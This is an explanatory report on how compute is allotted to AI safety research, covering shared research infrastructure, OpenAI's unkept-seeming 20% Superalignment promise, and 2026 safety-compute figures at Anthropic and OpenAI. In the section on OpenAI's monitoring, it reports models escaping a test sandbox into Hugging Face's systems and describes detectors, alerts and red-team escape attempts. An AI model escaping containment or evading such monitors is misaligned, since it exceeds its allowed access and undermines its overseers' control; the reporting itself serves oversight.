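In one example, a researcher gives a small Llama model the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three activations in one layer to 10. The model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth". A researcher can use an activation from one layer to change a later layer, but not an earlier one, because the model has already calculated the earlier layers.

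Researchers can safely share a model only if one person's experiment can't affect another's. NDIF accepts only graphs of recorded operations, and anyone who wants to change the weights works on a copy, so other users' experiments still run on the original model. Garçon, a similar system that Anthropic built for its own researchers, runs any code they write, so each user needs a separate copy of the model.

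Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared NDIF's speed with that of an ordinary cluster. On the cluster, loading time grew almost in proportion to the model's size, while on NDIF the model was already in memory. Sending the experiment over the internet added a roughly constant delay, so once a model was loaded, NDIF was faster only for models with three billion weights or more. They then tested Petals, an earlier system in which volunteers' computers each run a few layers of a model. Petals was about as fast as NDIF at ordinary inference but much slower at changing activations, because it has to send them to the researcher's computer and back.

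NDIF's hardware is modest. In June 2026 it had one server with eight H200s and six servers with four A40s, an older and smaller chip, according to NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*. The eight H200s have a total of 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough for Llama 405B. NDIF listed that model and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, as "warm" and two smaller Llama models as "hot", which probably means that it keeps the smaller models in memory and loads the large ones on request. The H200 server could not hold both large models at once, because they would take up 1,481 gigabytes even with DeepSeek R1 stored at one byte per weight. A researcher who wants to use the largest models may therefore have to wait for one to load, which removes much of NDIF's speed advantage.

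### Would more researchers study large models?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers to see which models researchers study. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Much better open-weight models existed by then, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that cost and engineering difficulty held researchers back. Some researchers may also have chosen small models because they are easier to understand or to compare with earlier work, and free access to a large model would not change those choices.

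More than 110 published papers have used NDIF or NNsight, by NDIF's count. NNsight also runs on a researcher's own GPUs, so the count doesn't show how many of those papers needed the shared model.

Access to NDIF is free for researchers and students with a US affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Others can download NNsight and the code for the NDIF service but must supply their own GPUs. NDIF's users also depend on its choice of models and on continued public money. The US National Science Foundation announced a $9 million grant for the project, according to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*. The foundation pays the grant in stages and had committed $6.2 million by October 2025, according to HigherGov, a site that tracks US government spending.

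Evaluations that need only a model's answers can use a simpler service. The National Research Platform, a computing network shared by American universities, runs several open-weight models that its users can query through a chat page or from their own software (National Research Platform's *NRP-Managed LLMs* explains how to connect). An evaluator could run a long list of test questions this way without renting a GPU, but could not study the model's activations.

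### Credits and fellowships

None of these shared systems gives researchers access to closed models such as Claude. Outside researchers have to test those models through the developer's service, and companies and funders sometimes cover the cost with credits. Credits for safety research typically last six to twelve months, according to Granted AI, a directory of grants. Applicants have to explain why their question needs so much compute. Most programmes accept applications all year, and others review them quarterly or annually.

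The number of runs a credit pays for depends on the length of the tasks. AISI's average run cost $10 under its 50-million-token limit. At that price, a $5,000 credit pays for 500 runs, or ten attempts at each of 50 tasks. A full 100-million-token run costs $85, so the same credit pays for 58 runs, enough for ten attempts at each of only five tasks. A credit may also expire before peer reviewers ask for another experiment.

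Fellowships pay for a researcher's time as well as compute. Longterm Wiki lists a programme, due to open in April 2026 with hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, that offers funding, compute and office space. Applicants must use AI as the main tool in their projects and take part in the hub's community, and the programme rarely gives money alone. Its subjects range from AI security to brain technology, so safety researchers compete for places with people from other fields.

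A fellowship at an AI company can give a researcher access that outside computing credits don't provide. For example, members of Anthropic's fellowship programme worked on the April 2026 experiment with nine AI agents, and the team could use Anthropic's production training system.

| Source of compute | Can the researcher train models? | Can the researcher study internals? | Who controls access? |
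|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS cluster | Yes | Yes, for open-weight models | CAIS, which approves and renews projects |
| NDIF | Mostly small additions, such as probes | Yes, for the models it hosts | NDIF, with US government funding |
| Credits for a closed model | Only if the company offers fine-tuning | No | The company that made the model |
| Credits for cloud GPUs | Yes, until the credit runs out | Yes, for open-weight models | The funder, and a cloud company with free GPUs |
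| Fellowship at an AI company | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | The company |

Credits from a developer give evaluators one more reason to stay on good terms with it. An evaluator who needs more credits might soften an embarrassing report, even if the company would not have penalized them for it. A charity can remove that pressure by paying the company's normal price, but the evaluator still depends on the company for access.

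## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute, 2023–2024

Safety researchers inside an AI company don't have to apply for credits or wait for a charity's cluster, but they depend on the executives who divide up the company's chips. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised a large amount of compute to one kind of safety research. Ten months later it closed the team leading that work, and people close to the team said it had received only a small part of the promised compute.

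### What OpenAI announced

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI's blog post *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a team that would try to solve this problem for "superintelligence", meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead the team, which aimed to succeed within four years.

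OpenAI stated the 20% promise twice in the post. In the opening paragraph, it introduced the team and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it added a time frame, promising "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for superintelligence alignment. OpenAI described the new team as its main bet but expected many other teams to contribute. It also said that the team's work would be in addition to its existing work to make current models such as ChatGPT safer.

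The words "to date" limited the promise to compute that OpenAI already had a claim to in July 2023. "Secured" is vaguer, because it could include chips that a supplier had agreed to deliver years later. From the start, news outlets interpreted the sentence in different ways. The Decoder took it to mean a fifth of the computing power secured by that day, while the South China Morning Post wrote of the computing power that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". Leike used a shorter version when he posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

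OpenAI needed a lot of compute because it planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and run it on a huge scale. In a 2026 New Yorker investigation of OpenAI, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote that the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. A billion dollars would pay for about 20 training runs like GPT-4's final one, if each cost the $50 million that Vipra and Myers West estimated.

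Leike told Farrow and Marantz that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool". If he was right, some researchers stayed at OpenAI partly because it had promised the team compute, though they could not have calculated how much.

### What the team received

Half a dozen people who knew the Superalignment team's work told Kahn (2024), for the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team's compute budget was never close to 20%. OpenAI revised each team's compute budget every quarter, and between budget meetings researchers could ask for "flex" compute, or extra GPUs for new projects. They said executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

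The team still produced research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, a problem Anthropic later gave to its agents. But one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

In November 2023, Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman. He said he regretted it after the staff rebelled. Altman returned, while Sutskever lost his board seat and never came back to work. The sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Five of them said the team's access got worse after he stopped working, while another said it had been short of compute from the beginning. Both accounts could be true, and in either case the team had to argue for compute that OpenAI had publicly promised.

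OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. On 17 May, Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute for crucial research. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company. Leike's statement is valuable evidence because he ran the team and spoke on the record, but he gave no figures.

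Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that it received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute. This is the best available figure, and Tech Brew also reported it. A researcher on the team said most of this compute was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, which had its worst chips. Team members believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

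The two investigations agree that the team got far less than 20%. The New Yorker's four sources may include some of Kahn's half-dozen, so there may be fewer than ten separate witnesses. Farrow and Marantz had hundreds of pages of internal documents, but they attributed the 1% to 2% figure to people rather than to a budget or a usage log. It is also unclear whether that figure refers to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 or to the larger amount it had later.

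Former employees had a strong reason to stay silent, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never done this and that he was embarrassed by the clause. Even so, the small number of people who complained publicly is weak evidence that other staff were satisfied.

Sutskever testified about the team under oath in 2026, when Elon Musk, another co-founder, took OpenAI to trial, accusing it of betraying its promise to remain a non-profit. He said the Superalignment team had been doing the company's most important work "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. His testimony supports the team's importance but does not show how many chips it had. The judge had warned lawyers not to turn the case into a trial about the dangers of AI,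 according to the Associated Press's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). The advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports. The case concerned OpenAI's founding as a charity, so its outcome does not settle whether the company kept its promise about compute.

### Was a shortage of chips the reason?

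GPUs were scarce in 2023, so the promise was hard to keep, especially in the first year. This fits the team's belief that better hardware was going to commercial work.

But the executives may have had other reasons to refuse. Sutskever had tried to remove Altman as chief executive, and after that his team had nobody of similar standing to defend it. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also seem to have favoured a different kind of safety research. In their reply to Leike's resignation, they emphasised testing models under development much more than working out theories for controlling future ones. If they thought the team's approach was less useful, they might have turned down some of its requests even with plenty of chips.

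A team of about 25 people may not have been able to use a fifth of OpenAI's compute. A billion dollars' worth would have been $40 million per person. The team did not yet have an automated researcher to run thousands of experiments, so it might reasonably have needed most of its compute near the end of the four years. This could justify a small budget in 2023, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI kept refusing requests for more or never gave the team a schedule.

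Compute was only one of the reasons people left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said he quit because he had lost trust in its leaders. In August 2024 he estimated that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

### OpenAI's answer to the senators

OpenAI said that it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw a possible case for this, although he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Researchers who work alongside the people building a model may find it easier to get their methods used. But combining their work with everyone else's makes it harder to measure how much compute goes to safety.

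On 22 July 2024 five U.S. senators wrote to Altman with a list of questions. They first asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on AI safety research. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was spending.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI was keeping the promise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). His letter explained that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", and not to one team. The passage on compute did not include a percentage spent so far or a list of steps. Altman posted a similar statement the next day, which NDTV reproduced. The wording had changed in several ways since the original announcement:

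| | Which compute | Over what period | For what work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | What it had secured to date | Four years | Superintelligence alignment |
| The senators' question, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | Not stated | Research on AI safety |
| OpenAI's reply, July 2024 | What it had secured by July 2023 | "Multi-year" | AI safety across the company |
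| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Not stated | Safety efforts across the company |

OpenAI could have kept its promise without giving the whole 20% to Sutskever and Leike's team, because it said in the 2023 post that it expected many teams to contribute. But the post described the work as superintelligence alignment and separated it from efforts to make current models safer. OpenAI's reply to the senators referred instead to AI safety in general, a much larger category. Under that broader description, OpenAI might count the compute it uses to test a new version of ChatGPT before release or to train it to refuse dangerous requests, which it would need to do anyway to sell the product.

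The reply is also hard to reconcile with Murati's reported remark to Leike. If OpenAI was still keeping the promise in July 2024, it could hardly have been unrealistic from the start. Both statements could be true if she meant only that giving the full 20% to one team was unrealistic, but that would mean OpenAI had let the team's own leader misunderstand the promise for months.

OpenAI has since said little to clear this up. In 2026 Altman told The New Yorker that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew. OpenAI declined to comment on its current approach to aligning very capable AI, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

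### The arithmetic of the promise

Even people on the team didn't know how to calculate the 20%. One person told Kahn that OpenAI never explained whether it meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

Suppose that the chips OpenAI had in July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year. The promise could then mean any of these:

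- OpenAI owes 20 units in total and can deliver them at any time before July 2027.
- OpenAI owes 5 units every year, which also adds up to 20.
- OpenAI owes 20 units every year, or 80 in total. This is the same as reserving a fifth of the original chips for the whole four years.

The company's total compute was growing, so each of these amounts would become a smaller share of it. For illustration, the next table assumes that the total triples every year, from 100 units in the first year to 300, 900 and 2,700. (Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI suggest faster growth, about fourfold a year.) The first row uses one possible late schedule of 2, 2, 2 and 14 units. The last row shows what many people probably thought OpenAI had promised, a fifth of all its compute each year.

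| What OpenAI owes | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units in total, mostly in the last year | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 units a year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 20 units a year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 20% of each year's total | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The last row comes to 800 units, 40 times as much as either of the first two. A researcher who joined OpenAI expecting 800 units and got 20 would feel cheated, but OpenAI could say it had kept its promise as originally worded.

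At the reported 1% to 2%, the team would get 1 to 2 units in the first year. OpenAI would have broken its promise if it owed 5 or 20 units that year, but not if it could deliver all 20 later. If the team received just 1% of OpenAI's compute every year, it would get 1, 3, 9 and 27 units, or 40 in total, twice what the narrowest interpretation requires. OpenAI could also deliver all 20 units in the fourth year, using about 0.7% of that year's compute.

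A unit of compute delivered in 2027 may be worth less to safety research than one delivered in 2023, because there is less time to use what researchers learn from it. The type of chip also matters, because if OpenAI counted GPUs rather than the calculations they can do, it could meet a target with its oldest machines, which the Superalignment team reportedly used for most of its work.

Nobody outside OpenAI can show that it has broken the literal promise, at least before July 2027. OpenAI never published how much compute it had secured by July 2023, so even a complete record of what safety teams used would not be enough to calculate the percentage. But accounts from current and former staff support the conclusion that OpenAI led its researchers to expect far more compute than it gave them.

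### How OpenAI could have made the promise checkable

OpenAI could have avoided most of this dispute with a more specific promise. For example, it could have promised that until June 2027, superintelligence alignment would receive at least 20% of the GPU-hours OpenAI used for research each quarter, that Leike would decide how to use them, and that OpenAI would publish the result every three months.

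This version specifies the pool of compute, which matters a lot. If half of OpenAI's compute went to research and half to serving customers, 20% of research compute would be only 10% of the total. A share of a growing pool also grows, while a fixed number of chips soon becomes a small part of what the company owns. To stop managers from meeting the target with old hardware, OpenAI could convert its GPU-hours into H100 equivalents, as Epoch AI does when it compares companies.

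The quarterly period would prevent OpenAI from putting off most of the compute until the last year. If the research needed more compute later, OpenAI could publish a rising schedule, such as 5% in the first year and 35% in the last, and outsiders could still check each step.

OpenAI would also need to define which work counts. Some experiments both make a model safer and improve the product, and reasonable people could disagree about whether to count them. OpenAI could report these experiments separately, so that readers could calculate the share with and without them.

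If OpenAI had put Leike in charge of the chips, his team would not have had to ask McGrew and Murati for each extra GPU. But chips might have sat idle when the team had no experiment ready. OpenAI could have lent those chips to other teams on condition that Leike could take them back at short notice.

The reports would have taken OpenAI little work, since it already revised its compute budget every quarter. If it did not want competitors to know how many chips it had, an outside auditor could have checked the figures and published only the percentage. Only a law could have forced OpenAI to keep such a promise, but its staff and the senators would have found out within a few months if the company had broken it.

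## How much compute Anthropic and OpenAI gave safety in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published the share of its compute that went to safety and specified the compute and the week that the figure covered. OpenAI had not given these details in 2023, and its numbers from the same months of 2026 are harder to interpret than Anthropic's. Its chief research officer reportedly said the company had moved 5% to 10% of its compute to safety, and the company said a new monitoring system added about 20% to the cost of some of its work.

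### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on 17 September, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. The post proposed three things that AI companies could measure and publish: how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. It also gave Anthropic's own results.

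Anthropic examined its compute use for one week, 13–20 July, and found that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work, Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Safety's share of all Anthropic's computing power was smaller, because the 6% is a share of research compute only.

Anthropic classed work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, and called its figures conservative for that reason. The rule still leaves room for judgement, because Anthropic had to decide whether its own projects served the two aims equally or leaned slightly towards safety.

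A single week may also be unusual, since large training runs start and stop. Suppose Anthropic uses 100 units of research compute, of which 6 go to safety and 40 to one big training run. When that run ends and its chips switch to serving customers, safety's share of research compute rises from 6% to 10%, although safety researchers have no more compute than before. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, according to Soni, which would show how much the share varies.

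### What the 12% refers to

News outlets disagree about what a second number from the same week, 12%, measures. Soni reported that it was safety's share of the compute used for research carried out by AI itself, and Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, understood the post in the same way. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote for Bloomberg that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) says that AI-driven research on all subjects used 12% of research compute.

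The Reuters version is more likely to be right. The Globes account matches it, and Bloomberg's range is consistent with it, although Bloomberg's wording could wrongly suggest that the percentages cover all of Anthropic's chips. All three outlets published within about a day of the post, while EconoTimes published more than five weeks later.

If Reuters is right, 12% of the compute used for AI-led research went to safety, twice the 6% average across all of Anthropic's research. AI-led research can't have used more than half of Anthropic's research compute, because 12% of half would account for the entire 6%. If it used a quarter, AI-led projects would account for half of all the safety compute, and only 4% of the compute used for research led by people would have gone to safety.

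A quarter is only a plausible figure. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, meaning it could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. That number measures work rather than chips, and it comes from a different month. A tilt towards safety in AI-led research would make sense, given that Anthropic's agents had looked for ways to correct faults in models in earlier experiments. But as EconoTimes interprets the 12%, it doesn't show how much of the agents' compute went to safety.

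### What 6% might be worth

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is about $770 million a week. If half of it paid for research, the safety share for the July week would be worth about $23 million:

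$770 million × 50% × 6% ≈ $23 million

Over a full quarter, that would be about $300 million, more than two-thirds of Anthropic's total compute spending in 2023. The 50% is an assumption, so the real amount could be much higher or lower. Even so, a small share of a large company's research compute can be far more than any university or charity could offer.

With spending growing fourfold a year, Anthropic could halve the share of compute it gives to safety over a year and still double the amount. For evaluations of the newest models, that might only match the increase in compute they need.

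### OpenAI's 5% to 10%

The evidence for OpenAI's reallocation is weaker. *Anthropic and OpenAI Redirect Resources to AI Safety Amid Revenue Losses* is HeadTopics' summary of a Breitbart article. It reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review in September that OpenAI had shifted 5% to 10% of its computing resources from training new models to safety work. His statement has passed through three outlets, and a qualifying phrase such as "of our research compute" could easily have been dropped.

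That phrase would matter. Suppose OpenAI has 100 units of compute and uses 40 to serve customers, 40 to train new models and 20 for other research. Chen's statement could then mean any of these:

| If the percentage refers to | Compute that moved to safety |
|---|---|
| All of OpenAI's compute | 5–10 units |
| Research and training | 3–6 units |
| Training of new models only | 2–4 units |

Each number is a change in the compute used for safety. If safety already used 3 units, it would have between 5 and 13 afterwards, depending on the row. The estimate that the Superalignment team got 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute can't be used as the starting point, because it covered only one team, which closed in 2024.

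"Safety work" is also a broad term. HeadTopics reports that OpenAI reassigned staff to security, safety and alignment together after a serious security incident in the summer. Better security can stop a model from breaking out of a test, but researchers would still have to work out how to train a model that doesn't try to. If most of the compute went to security and monitoring, OpenAI's alignment researchers may have gained little from the change.

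### A monitoring system that adds 20%

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated, when the models got out of it and into Hugging Face's systems. In August, OpenAI announced much wider monitoring. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the monitoring covered all training and evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools. It also covered all inference with Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released.

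OpenAI uses detectors that need little compute to check a model's internal activity at every token, according to Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*. The detectors pass suspicious cases to specialised AI agents, which use more compute to investigate them. The system also checks the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. It can page OpenAI's safety, security and research staff, and OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't clear the alert in that time, the run stops.

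OpenAI put the cost at "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". The number happens to match the company's 2023 promise, but Xataka points out that it isn't a share of OpenAI's GPUs, budget or researchers. If *m* is the monitored inference as a fraction of all the computing OpenAI does apart from monitoring, then:

monitoring's share of all compute = 0.2 × *m* ÷ (1 + 0.2 × *m*)

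| Part of OpenAI's other computing that it monitors | Monitoring's share of all compute |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 16.7% |

Even if OpenAI monitored everything, monitoring would take less than 20% of its total compute, because the total includes the monitoring itself. The Next Web reports that OpenAI did not say how much of its compute the system covers. That fraction has probably grown since August. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI said it was monitoring its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. The 20% figure may not hold for all of this work, since Xataka notes that the compute required depends heavily on the workload.

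Even if OpenAI published the share, that figure wouldn't measure safety research. If people sent Astra twice as many requests, monitoring would need about twice as much compute, but this wouldn't teach anyone anything new about making models safe. A detector that caught the same problems with less compute would lower the share without making anyone less safe. Monitoring can even leave less compute for research, because both use the same kinds of chips. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers, so the compute has to come out of its own budget.

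Anthropic also monitors its agents. Soni reports that about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and that Anthropic screened every action before an agent could carry it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000. If Anthropic counts the compute for this screening as safety work, part of its safety share also goes toward operating its agents.

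### Where the chips went during the pauses

While it tightened its security, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI's largest planned training run was also on hold when the company announced the pause on 18 August. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

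A pause can free a lot of compute. If OpenAI had been using 10,000 GPUs for the training it stopped, two weeks would have released:

10,000 GPUs × 14 days × 24 hours = 3.36 million GPU-hours

This is about 37 times as much as Google's Gemma Scope project needed. But OpenAI could have used the GPUs to serve customers or for training that the pause didn't cover, and it may have kept some idle so that training could restart quickly. OpenAI was also rebuilding its research systems to isolate its models, and it cut a whole cluster off from the internet. Engineers probably had to take some machines out of use for this work.

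The Next Web reports that OpenAI ran smaller training jobs and evaluations in the meantime to test its safeguards. Some compute therefore went to safety work during this period, but the article gives no amount, and testing safeguards is narrower than safety research. Chen's reported statement comes closest to a claim that chips moved from training to safety, but HeadTopics does not connect it to the August pause, and he may have been describing a longer-lasting change.

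Safety researchers would also have needed experiments ready to run. A team that learns of a free cluster on the day a pause begins may spend much of the two weeks writing code and preparing data. AI agents could make better use of a cluster at short notice because they can start many small experiments at once, as they did in Anthropic's trials.

Some of the new demand for compute continues after a pause ends. OpenAI's November post describes teams of its strongest models constantly trying to escape from its test systems, reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before release. Because these tests recur with each new model, they are a more regular reason to give chips to safety work than a two-week gap in training.

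### When safety delays the next model

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Time that safety concerns now limit development as much as access to data-centre computing power does, according to HeadTopics. If he is right, safety teams have a better argument for getting chips than in 2023. When OpenAI can't release a model until it meets a safety standard, the work needed to meet that standard also brings in revenue. OpenAI confirmed in November that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons.

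This argument mostly supports tests that could clear GPT-6.1 Astra for release, and does little to support research on models that may not exist for years, which was the Superalignment team's subject. Pachocki also described alignment work across the industry as already running at maximum speed. Taken literally, this would mean that more chips wouldn't help much because the limit was people or ideas. It is hard to know how literally he meant it, and as one of OpenAI's research leaders, he has a reason to say that the company is doing all it can.

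Anthropic announced its own delays in late 2026. HeadTopics reports that Amodei postponed training of Anthropic's next model by six weeks and committed the company to waiting 14 days before using any new model to help build the next one. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety projects and was reassigning 100 more, which Amodei called a substantial fraction of its technical staff.

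These changes in time and staff could affect compute in different ways. The six-week delay frees any chips that Anthropic had reserved for the next model, at least until training starts. The 14-day wait may free very few, because older models can continue the research. The extra staff will need chips of their own. If the number of safety researchers rose by half and their total compute stayed the same, each would have a third less.

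### Why the percentages can't be compared

It would be wrong to conclude from these figures that OpenAI gives safety more than Anthropic does, because they measure different things:

| Figure | Percentage of what | When | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 6% | Compute used for AI research | 13–20 July 2026 | Safety work, without projects that serve capability equally |
| Anthropic, 12% | Probably compute used for AI-led research | 13–20 July 2026 | The same |
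| OpenAI, 5–10% | "Computing resources", which may or may not mean all of them | Reported in September 2026 | Compute moved to safety work, on top of what it already had |
| OpenAI, about 20% | The inference that OpenAI monitors | From August 2026 | Monitoring only |

The share of compute that a company reports for safety depends on what it counts as safety and which total it divides by. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented example of how an AI company might report its compute. Research that improves capabilities takes 64%, other research 4%, serving customers 21%, and classifiers that watch for misuse 4%, while 7% is idle. If all the "other research" is safety research, this company could truthfully say that safety gets 4% of its compute or 6% of its research compute. If it also counted the classifiers as safety, it could say 8% of its compute.

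A company's reported safety share depends just as much on how it defines safety research. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic excludes a project from the safety category only if it helps capabilities at least as much as safety. Suppose that out of 100 units of research compute, 3 go to work that helps only safety, 3 to work that mostly helps safety, and 4 to work that helps safety and capabilities equally. Dean and Larsen would put the safety share at 3%, Anthropic would put it at 6%, and a company that counted everything with a safety benefit would report 10%.

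Any of these rules could be useful if a company applied it consistently. Anthropic could track whether safety's share of its compute rises or falls by applying its rule to more than one week. Comparing companies would require a common rule and a common definition of the compute pool, and probably an outsider to sort a sample of both companies' projects.

### How outsiders could check a safety share

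Dean and Larsen want to verify that companies have slowed their work on capabilities, but most of their method would also work for a safety share:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time, and the person or agent responsible. For research jobs it also keeps the code and data.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100 equivalents, and sorts the jobs into categories with the help of AI and human reviewers. Idle chips get a category of their own.
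3. It publishes the totals, for example every two weeks, with its method, its estimated error and descriptions of about 30 projects that it says don't improve capabilities. It picks these at random, with larger projects more likely to appear.
4. An independent auditor checks the result.

The random sample would make large false claims risky. If a tenth of the compute in that category went to capabilities research, the chance that none of it appeared among 30 projects would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be about 55%, so a small exaggeration would often go unnoticed. Both figures assume that the descriptions are honest and that a reader can recognise a project in the wrong category.

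The loopholes that most worry Dean and Larsen include running computations on someone else's chips and misclassifying capabilities work. They argue that the basic method isn't reliable enough when a company has a strong reason to cheat, but that additional checks could limit the error to about 6%. That is accurate enough to show whether capabilities research has fallen from 66% of compute to 20%, the change in their main example. If the error means six percentage points, though, it is as large as Anthropic's whole safety share, and an auditor couldn't distinguish a company that gives safety 6% of its compute from one that gives it 3%.

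Other measurements could help catch mistakes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how a company divides its research spending between staff and capital such as chips. If a company reported a large rise in safety compute but no change in how much time its researchers spent on safety, an auditor would have reason to ask why. AI agents might be using the chips, or the company might have changed its definition of safety compute. The paper says that no single measure is enough, and that companies may be willing to share some measures only with governments or auditors.

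An outside organisation may be unable to publish much of what an AI company shows it. In October 2026, METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could say when Anthropic had done so. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

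In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says the redactions included an analysis of possible bottlenecks in AI research. That analysis might have helped show whether chips, people or something else was holding research back. Readers instead have to rely on METR's judgement, though METR did list the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

A safety share should be easier to confirm under the same terms, because Anthropic has already published the percentage. An auditor could examine the job logs in private and say whether 6% was right, without revealing any experiment or the number of chips. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Their work will include checking measurements like this one.

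## The US National AI Research Resource

Researchers outside the AI companies can also apply to a government for computing time. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers in the United States free time on government-funded supercomputers, along with cloud credits and software that companies donate. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the programme. Its first call for proposals, in January 2024, gave research on safe and trustworthy AI priority over every other subject.

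### From the 2020 law to the pilot

NAIRR goes back to the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which led to a federal task force on the subject. In January 2023 the task force published a plan for a full national resource costing about $2.6 billion over six years. It warned that unequal access to computing limits "the breadth of ideas incorporated into AI innovations", as quoted in CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot Estimating Compute* (2024).

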